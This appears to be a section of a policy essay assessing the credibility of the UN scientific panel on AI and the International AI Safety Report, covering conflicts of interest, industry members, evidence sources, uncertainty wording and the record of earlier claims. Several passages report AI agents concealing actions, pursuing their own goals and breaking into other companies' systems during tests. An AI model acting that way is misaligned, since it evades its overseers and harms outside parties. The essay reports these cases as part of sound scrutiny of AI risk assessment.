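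The critics declared interests too. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating such a panel. She therefore had a reason to want it to succeed, which makes her criticism somewhat unexpected, although she may also have wanted the panel to follow her group's design more closely. The researchers' laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. One of the researchers' complaints is that the panel neglects existing rules such as the EU's AI Act, and a suspicious reader could link that complaint to the EU funding. The website that published the article disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the donors the article criticises. These interests do not refute the argument, which anyone can check against the panel's documents, but they show how hard it is to find an AI policy specialist with no relevant interests.

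The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have answered the criticism point by point. Its FAQ mentions the duty to disclose, but at least one version predates the article. On 21 September the panel repeated that its secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN does not review the findings. This partly answers the question about states by ruling out formal UN approval of the text, but it doesn't address the requests for members' declarations or details of donations. The panel also does not appear to have published rules of procedure, although Oweke warned in June that it would have to write its own.

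Four days after that announcement, the journalist Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A donor with money in a developer would have a stake in the panel's conclusions, so readers should be able to examine such ties. The ties may not have influenced the panel, however. Its first thematic brief concerned a serious security failure at OpenAI and questioned how developers train their agents, which an investor in OpenAI would probably not have wanted.

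### One school of thought or several?

Tucker and colleagues also suggested that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI reflected the interests of its best-known members. Bengio's account from inside the panel suggests otherwise. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, slides prepared for the UN in May 2026, Glenn (2026) quoted him as saying that members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights. Bengio described "pushback" against more hypothetical risks, both from members with ties to industry and from "ordinary academics". He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might plausibly follow.

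The quotation is second-hand, and Jerome Glenn, who campaigns for international rules on artificial general intelligence, had a reason to stress that the panel was neglecting the subject. If the quotation is accurate, Bengio's school of thought does not control the panel. But the forecast was at least partly wrong. The preliminary report warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and the September brief was entirely about agents and the risk of losing control. Between the two, the attack on Hugging Face had given sceptical members new evidence. That evidence explains the change of emphasis more easily than one faction's dominance does, though confirming this would require the panel's records.

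The episode also shows why an employer's name is a poor guide to a member's reasons. In September, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, a report from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, quoted Barral, the Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer may benefit from this view, but other members reached something similar without the same incentive. Ressa, who has no such job, also criticised the way people talk about existential risk, and Bengio called for a rational discussion of what scientists know and where they disagree.

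McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN has influenced the panel, which shares its long-standing assumption that poorer countries need to adopt AI to develop. He thinks this could deepen their dependence on the companies whose power worries the panel. The similarity is real, but it doesn't prove that the UN controlled the panel, because members from developing countries may have their own reasons for wanting wider access. A better test of independence would be whether the panel considered the case for slower adoption and explained why it disagreed. If it never considered that case, the UN's assumptions could have shaped the review without any official interfering.

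### Rules on conflicts of interest

Other scientific bodies have faced the same problem and disagree about how much the public needs to see. Tucker and colleagues compare the rules at the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency. The EU has stricter rules for the experts who advise on enforcing its AI Act. The table adds those rules and the UN panel's to the comparison.

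| Body | What happens to members' declarations | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews them | The committee, in confidence |
| WHO | The organisation discloses interests before meetings and reports | Outsiders can see the disclosed interests |
| European Medicines Agency | The agency publishes individual forms | Anyone, through a searchable database |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Applicants declare their own and close relatives' relevant interests and must update them; members should be independent of any AI provider | Anyone, since the AI Act requires the declarations to be public |
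| UN scientific panel on AI | Candidates declare interests at nomination and must keep declaring them | The resolution requires no publication and names no reviewer |

People may be more candid about a spouse's investments if their declarations are confidential, and a committee with the full facts can stop a member from working on a chapter where they have a conflict of interest. But readers then have to trust the committee. A searchable public database lets journalists and rival experts look for omissions, which is especially useful when the panel is new and has no record to judge. But it gives members less privacy and may put off a few good candidates.

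As Tucker and colleagues argue, the European agency's approach suits the UN panel best because several of the panel's members work for companies with a stake in its conclusions. Publishing members' interests would not be enough on its own. A database can show that a member works for Meta, but readers also need to know whether he helped write a passage on openly available models, which Meta has released. They could learn this from a recusal rule, or even from a list of who drafted each section.

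For its own AI panel, the European Union (2025) goes further than disclosure and wants members to be "independent from any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. Its rules also require experts to declare interests that people might reasonably think compromise them, and to make a new declaration whenever circumstances change. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, wanted to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* quotes an earlier draft that barred experts with "financial or other interests" in a provider. Such strictness makes sense for a body whose advice may lead to action against a particular company, but it is less obviously necessary for one that summarises research.

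The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent. Panels therefore have a practical reason to care about appearances. But a panel that removed every member whom somebody accused would reward weak allegations and let its opponents choose its membership. Published rules help because the panel can apply the same standard to everyone.

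Most rules also cover only one role at a time. Kahl observes that Bengio chaired the British-commissioned review and joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British-backed programme that funds AI alignment research. Bengio also leads a project that the programme supports at LawZero, a non-profit he co-heads. Each position may have had proper safeguards, but Kahl found no public sign that anyone had assessed them together. Kahl does not argue that Bengio changed a finding in return for funding, and the obvious explanation for the overlap is that governments keep asking the same well-known expert for help. But the overlap makes Bengio more dependent on British officials than any one declaration would show. A single public record of all his roles and grants would deal with most of the problem with little effort.

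### Should people from industry take part?

The case for excluding company employees is strongest when a review assesses their employer's products. The employer can promote or dismiss them, and many own shares in the company. Even employees who argue in good faith may be biased, because someone who works every day with colleagues who think a safeguard is adequate may come to believe it too.

At least six of the UN panel's forty members work for companies that develop AI. They can't outvote the others, but if members feel they must agree on the wording, a few objections can soften a passage or remove it. Bengio's reported account of the pushback suggests that this is possible, although he attributed the pushback to academics as well. Published rules for settling disagreements would help readers judge how much influence a small group could have.

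One argument against excluding company employees is that people who build frontier models know things that academics often don't, such as how a training method fails in practice and which safeguards engineers find workable. But how much a review gains from them depends on which employees join. Nickel works on the alignment of frontier AI and Savarese specialises in agents, so their knowledge bears directly on the panel's subject. Tadesse's laboratory develops applications for social problems, which is valuable experience for a report on AI's opportunities but less relevant to controlling the most capable models. None of the forty works at OpenAI or Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements also limit what any employee can share, so appointing one does not give the panel access to company secrets.

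A ban could also narrow the panel's range. Under a rule like the EU's, the six members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Sberbank and Multiverse would probably have to leave. Others might have to follow, depending on how broadly the UN defined an interest in a provider. They could include Vukosi Marivate, a South African professor who co-founded the company Lelapa AI, and Leslie Teo, who leads work on a large language model at AI Singapore, a public programme. In places with few AI specialists, the people who do the research often also start the companies and advise the government. A strict ban might therefore remove several of the people best placed to explain what AI is doing outside the richest countries.

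A reasonable compromise is to let people from industry contribute without controlling the report. They could answer questions, submit evidence and comment on drafts, as companies already do for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel could publish their comments and its replies. Employees whose knowledge is hard to replace could serve as panel members, provided they didn't draft passages on their employer's products or help decide what those passages say.

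Company employees can also make a critical finding more convincing. The September brief warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. If Barral, Nickel and Tadesse personally endorsed that conclusion, they did so against their employers' apparent interest, and readers should give it extra weight. The effect is a little weaker because the incident was at OpenAI, their employers' competitor. The panel also asks only for broad agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the three endorsed the conclusion or merely didn't object to it. Readers could tell if the panel recorded which members support each main finding.

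## How credibility is judged

Independent experts can be wrong about something that a government's own expert gets right. In 2007 the IPCC, the climate panel whose authors are unpaid scientists, reported a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. In November 2009 India's environment ministry released a paper by V. K. Raina, a retired official of the government's Geological Survey, who found no sign that the glaciers were disappearing that quickly. The ministry had an obvious interest in the subject because India was about to negotiate over emissions in Copenhagen. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC withdrew its claim. The date had come from a report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a magazine's account of one glaciologist's views.

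Raina was not always right. He also doubted that warming explained the glaciers' retreat, and later satellite studies found that the glaciers were losing ice faster than before. Readers could not have predicted which of his claims would turn out to be right just by knowing who had employed him. They would have to examine the content: where the evidence comes from, how the authors chose and checked it, how they express uncertainty, and how well their earlier statements have held up.

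### Where the evidence comes from

In the summary of its preliminary report, the United Nations' scientific panel says that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can accomplish doubles every four to seven months, a claim officials are likely to remember. The panel attributes this finding to "one study" without giving a reference, but a chart later in the report shows similar figures, adapted from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch used measurements by METR, a California non-profit that tests what AI agents can do.

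METR pays people with relevant skills to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The panel's summary leaves out this rate, so a minister could easily take "can accomplish" to mean that the agent succeeds more than half the time.

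The range of four to seven months seems to reflect a change over time. The chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. An official who reads the range as uncertainty about one steady trend would miss the finding that progress had sped up.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. The second figure is below the panel's range. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth and would lengthen the shorter doubling time somewhat. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The panel cites the page with that warning, yet it projects in its summary that, if the trend continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers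 days or weeks. The projection may prove correct, but it goes beyond what METR could reliably measure.

METR is not a developer, but it has ties to several. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR depends on companies for access to unreleased models and has accepted free access and computing credits from them, though it says it takes no payment for its evaluations. A company that disliked its results could stop cooperating. These ties are weaker than employment, and METR publishes its methods in enough detail for outsiders to dispute them. The British government's own tests, run by a body that companies do not fund, gave a similar result, with a doubling time of five months for cyber tasks.

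Other claims in the panel's report have weaker support. The panel writes that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", but its source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The panel applied one company's figure about itself to the whole industry.

The panel also reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI paid Epoch to create the test and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. In June 2026, Epoch found that 42% of the problems contained errors. The upward trend is probably real, because wrong answers in the key are more likely to lower a good model's score than to raise it. However, the passage mentions neither the funding nor the errors.

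Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them while criticising such evidence elsewhere. The panel's members warn that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues say the panel can't both criticise such evidence and rely on it without explaining how it corrects for the source.

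One reply is that little other evidence is available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers usually grant deeper access under individual contracts, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, and would gain from the audits they recommend. But their account agrees with the panel's complaint that government experts mainly receive the test data companies choose to share.

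The main alternative to developers' figures is testing by governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's own tests, which began in November 2023. The report covers areas that matter to national security and public safety, so a panel could use it to check developers' figures on cyber capabilities, for example. It can't replace those figures, because the institute sees unreleased models only with the companies' consent and does not measure everything a global panel needs to cover.

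The panel can therefore be excused for relying on developers when evidence is scarce, but it should still have said which claims depend on them. It could label each figure in a few words, such as "measured by the developer", "measured by an outside group with the developer's help", or "measured by a government". Readers could then consider how the source might be biased. A company has reason to exaggerate how useful its model is and to play down how dangerous it is. Its incentives are mixed for hacking, because a frightening result can also advertise the model's abilities.

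A claim's credibility often depends more on whether outsiders can check it than on who made it. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company had an interest in publicising this, but OpenBSD's maintainers could check the code for the flaw themselves. Nobody outside Google can check Pichai's 75% figure in the same way.

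### How authors choose and check their sources

The UN panel's reference list has 386 entries, but the report does not explain how members searched for them or what they left out. Several works appear twice, including the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel relies on that edition for some of its most important points, such as the evidence dilemma and the limits of current governance. When the two reviews agree on these points, the panel is partly repeating the earlier report.

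At least seven of the forty members appear in the list as authors, so members judged the importance of their own findings. This is unavoidable when a panel consists of leading researchers, and their work may well be the best available.

One entry shows why readers need to follow references. The panel writes that a healthcare assistant in "a national digital health application" made the right diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a foreign rival. The source is a trade magazine article about a product from the health business of Sberbank, a Russian bank, that uses the bank's AI model, GigaChat. The panel names neither the product nor the company. Panel member Andrei Neznamov works for the bank. Nothing shows that he suggested the example, and the figure may be accurate, but most readers would want to know about the connection before relying on the figure.

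Outside reviewers might have caught some of these problems. The panel's members held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones in the three months before publication, but they say wider consultation with external experts is still to come. The label "preliminary" is therefore honest, but news coverage tends to drop it, and a minister may quote the figures long before anyone has checked them.

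The *International AI Safety Report* had far more outside scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues list about 30 civil society organisations and 70 individual "informal reviewers" for the 2026 edition, besides the companies and the advisory panel. They name the individuals without their employers, although James Manyika is a senior executive at Google and Allan Dafoe works at Google DeepMind.

The same few specialists also appear in several roles. Anson Ho of Epoch AI was in the writing group. His colleague Jean-Stanislas Denain was an informal reviewer and had commented on the first Key Update by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025. He then co-wrote one of the analyses that the UN panel cites for its claim that progress may be accelerating. People who know the measurements well can stop authors from misreading them, but they are less likely to ask whether the measurements deserve so much attention.

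A long list of reviewers doesn't show whether the authors took their comments seriously. The glacier claim had gone through the IPCC's review process, and at least one reviewer had asked how certain the date was. After the error came to light, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the council's report, found that the authors had not considered the reviewers' comments carefully enough, and that the editors responsible for checking the replies had missed this.

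The 2007 assessment had received about 90,000 comments, so the committee recommended that review editors summarise the most important issues in writing. Authors would have to answer those in detail and other substantive comments briefly, but could ignore points of grammar. The committee also wanted clearer rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed, and labels to identify them.

The IPCC publishes its drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. None of the main AI reviews does this. California's working group comes closest, since it described the main changes it made in response to comments. Readers of the Gladstone report cannot identify many of the people whose interviews it relies on. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its responses to experts. The Council's system would suit the panel well, because a year is enough time to answer the twenty most important comments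 but not thousands.

### How authors express uncertainty

The InterAcademy Council's committee also found that the IPCC's three working groups described uncertainty in different ways. One mostly used a likelihood scale, on which "very likely" meant a probability above 90%. Another mostly used a confidence scale, on which "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being correct. The third described the amount of evidence and how much experts agreed about it.

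The second group's summary caused the most concern. It assigned high confidence to some statements that had little evidence behind them, such as a warning that crop yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. Other statements were so vague that almost any outcome would fit them, so high confidence in them meant very little.

The committee recommended that every group describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, and explain how it reached its ratings. It also said that authors should give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and should print the numbers beside the words used to express likelihood. The IPCC issued new guidance for all three groups later that year.

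Neither of the two main international AI reviews appears to define its terms in this way. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government published, says in its summary that there is "broad consensus" that current AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control. It does not state how many experts must agree for a consensus to be broad, or how their views were established. It also reports that some experts think loss of control within several years is "likely", which one reader might take to mean a 55% chance and another 90%.

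The UN panel relies even more on words such as "may" and "could". Its members write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This claim would be true whether the chance was one in ten or one in a million, and no future event could show it to be wrong. The InterAcademy Council criticised statements of this kind.

A probability for catastrophe would be an improvement only if someone had a sound basis for it. The committee itself advised against giving numbers for poorly defined outcomes, and "loss of control" covers many different events. The scale for evidence and agreement would still help officials, who could see "limited evidence, low agreement" on loss of control and "strong evidence, high agreement" on AI-assisted fraud, especially if the panel used the same terms in every edition.

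Readers can also misinterpret terms that have been defined. In experiments on the IPCC's vocabulary, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers took "very likely" to mean well below the IPCC's 90% threshold, even when they could look up the definition. Their interpretations were more accurate when the number appeared beside the word. The 2026 International AI Safety Report partly adopts this approach by including forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects numerical predictions from experts.

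### What happened to earlier claims

Enough time has passed to check statements in the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The table lists five from its summary and chair's note. Three describe what systems could do at the time, one is a projection, and one reports a developer's results.

| Statement in the January 2025 edition | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is unreliable at carrying out extended tasks on computers | By early 2026 agents could reliably do some half-hour coding tasks; by May one could do tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time | Fair when written, soon out of date |
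| Systems have shown ability in cyber tasks of low and medium complexity | An agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major 2025 competition; in 2026 a model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Fair when written, soon out of date |
| There is broad consensus that current AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | The 2026 edition still found this; that July, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems | Still holds on the report's definition, with less margin |
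| If trends continue, some models will use about 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026 than the largest of 2023 | One of the largest models of 2025 used about ten times more, on outside estimates | Unsettled, but probably too high |
| OpenAI's o3 does much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests | The released model scored about 10% on FrontierMath in an outside test, against the 25% OpenAI had announced | Right about the direction, too high on one test |

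The first two statements understated how capable AI would be for most of the time officials were using the report. PR Newswire's announcement of the 2026 edition gives the competition result. The UN panel's figures also show that hacking abilities improved quickly, with the best score on a test of reproducing known flaws in real software rising from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

The third statement is harder to score. OpenAI was able to take steps to contain its agents after the July break-in, so the incident does not meet the report's definition of loss of control. But it involved some of the abilities that the 2025 edition listed as likely precursors, such as gaining unauthorised access to digital systems.

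The projection about training compute was probably too high. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about ten times more training compute than the largest model of 2023. Reaching a hundredfold increase would have required another tenfold increase in eighteen months. Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders may never be able to confirm whether the projection was wrong. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, which would explain how capabilities could grow faster than expected while training compute grew more slowly.

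The o3 result is the clearest case of the report overstating AI's abilities. In his note, Bengio relied on early results from OpenAI and warned that there was no public information about the model's real-world abilities. When Epoch tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI misreported its result. The case still shows the risk of adding a developer's announcement to a review at the last minute.

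Two other statements in the 2025 edition have not clearly been proved wrong. It warned of job losses without giving a date, and it stated that real attempts to make biological weapons still required substantial expertise. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk remained poorly understood.

Five statements are too few to measure a report's accuracy, and a different selection could give a different impression. A more serious limitation is that the most important statements were too broad to test. The report said that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". No outcome could contradict that, so being right about it does not make the report more credible.

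If a review's experts gave numerical forecasts, readers could score their accuracy. A common method, the Brier score, takes the probability a forecaster gave to an event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to something that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Over a few dozen forecasts, the average would show whether the experts knew more than someone who was guessing. It would be less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophes, because a panel cannot build up a record on events that have never happened.

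### Do the reviews exaggerate catastrophic risk, or play it down?

Some critics think reviews of frontier AI give catastrophe too much weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. This would give people time to notice problems and respond. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory to base them on.

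Kapoor was in the writing group for both full editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their participation does not mean that they endorse the result, but it makes it harder to claim that the authors excluded sceptics. The report is also compatible with their point about probabilities, because it describes how loss of control might happen without giving a figure for its likelihood.

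The argument about slow adoption is strongest for employment and weaker for hacking, because an attacker does not need to reorganise a company before using a new model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting them.

Tucker and colleagues also fear that exaggeration, by presenting existing rules as unfit for frontier models, could push governments into reckless measures. Their example is an American export-control order of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The order shows that governments can act abruptly, but the panel's report, published on 1 July, can't have caused it. Still, officials who hear only about the weaknesses of current law may overlook powers they already have.

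Others think every official review greatly understates the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers do not know how to give AI the goals they intend, and that a system far more capable than people would therefore kill everyone. On this view, a review badly misleads readers if it presents loss of control as one of thirteen risks and reports opinions from "implausible" to "likely" as though they deserved equal attention.

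A review of published evidence can't go as far as Yudkowsky and Soares, because their conclusion concerns systems that nobody has built. It can set out their argument and identify the steps that experts dispute. The UN panel does a little of this. It states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, and cites a 2015 paper that both men co-wrote. The panel can accept that statement without accepting their forecast, since better methods might arrive in time or governments might limit the systems.

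Research on climate science gives a more general reason to expect understatement. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that scientists' habits of restraint have led them to underestimate several effects of warming. In their account, researchers fear being embarrassed by a false alarm more than by a missed danger, and they demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions. This is only a tendency, since the glacier error was an overstatement. The AI reviews share the conditions that produce it, such as large panels, rounds of comments and a need for broad agreement.

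The 2025 edition's record gives this argument some support on capabilities, because its most important errors underestimated how capable AI would soon become. The record gives less support on catastrophic risk, because a system can become much better at coding without becoming uncontrollable, and nobody can yet say whether the edition's assessment of that risk was correct. Both groups of critics would therefore learn more from a review that explained what evidence would change its conclusions than from one that changed its wording to be closer to their views.

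### Being believed and deserving belief

Readers seldom apply these tests. They tend to judge a report by who wrote it and who paid for it. The best experiments on how readers respond to that information come from medicine.

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American doctors, and 269 replied. The trials varied in quality. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some did not mention funding.

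The odds that a doctor would express greater confidence in a trial's results were 29% lower when a company was named as the funder than when no funder was named. If half of the doctors would otherwise have given a high rating, about 42% would do so when a company was named. The odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were 48% lower for a trial funded by a company than for one funded by the NIH. Doctors were much more willing to prescribe after a rigorous trial than after a mediocre one, but they marked down company-funded trials by about the same amount at every level of quality.

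An earlier trial with readers of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had a similar result. Chaudhry and colleagues (2002) sent 300 readers the same short paper about pain from shingles. Those who were told that the authors worked for a company and might own shares in it found the paper less important, less valid and less believable than those who were told that the authors had no competing interests.

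Some distrust of industry-funded research is reasonable. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of many earlier studies, found that research funded by manufacturers was 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. A doctor who slightly discounts every company trial is therefore responding to a real pattern, though the discount is unfair to some trials.

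Disclosure can also change what advisers do. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Their suggestions averaged about $24 when they knew the students would be told about this, compared with about $20 when the students would not be told. Students who were told allowed for the bias, but not enough, and guessed higher than students who were not. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt the warning freed them to do so.

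None of these experiments concerned AI. Officials reading about frontier models may react differently from doctors reading about drugs, partly because they know less about the subject and have fewer ways to judge the quality of the evidence. Researchers could easily run a similar experiment in which civil servants read the same passage on AI-assisted hacking, with the evidence attributed to a developer, a government institute or nobody.

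Experts can also gain trust by how they present their work. *Credibility in Policy Expertise*, a study of twelve policy research settings, describes how researchers position themselves between "the world of ideas" and the world of policy. They may contrast slow, rigorous research with quick, responsive analysis, or pure research with work that attracts funding. The UN panel makes a similar distinction when it calls its mandate "scientific, not political". That description may be accurate, but it is not evidence that the panel interpreted the METR study correctly.

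The medical experiments suggest that panels have an incentive not to disclose their interests. In Kesselheim's study, doctors trusted a trial with a declared company sponsor less than one with no statement about funding, although the second could have had the same sponsor. Readers may therefore trust a panel that volunteers a conflict of interest less than one that stays silent. Compulsory disclosure removes the advantage of silence, because readers can then treat a missing statement as a breach of the rules.
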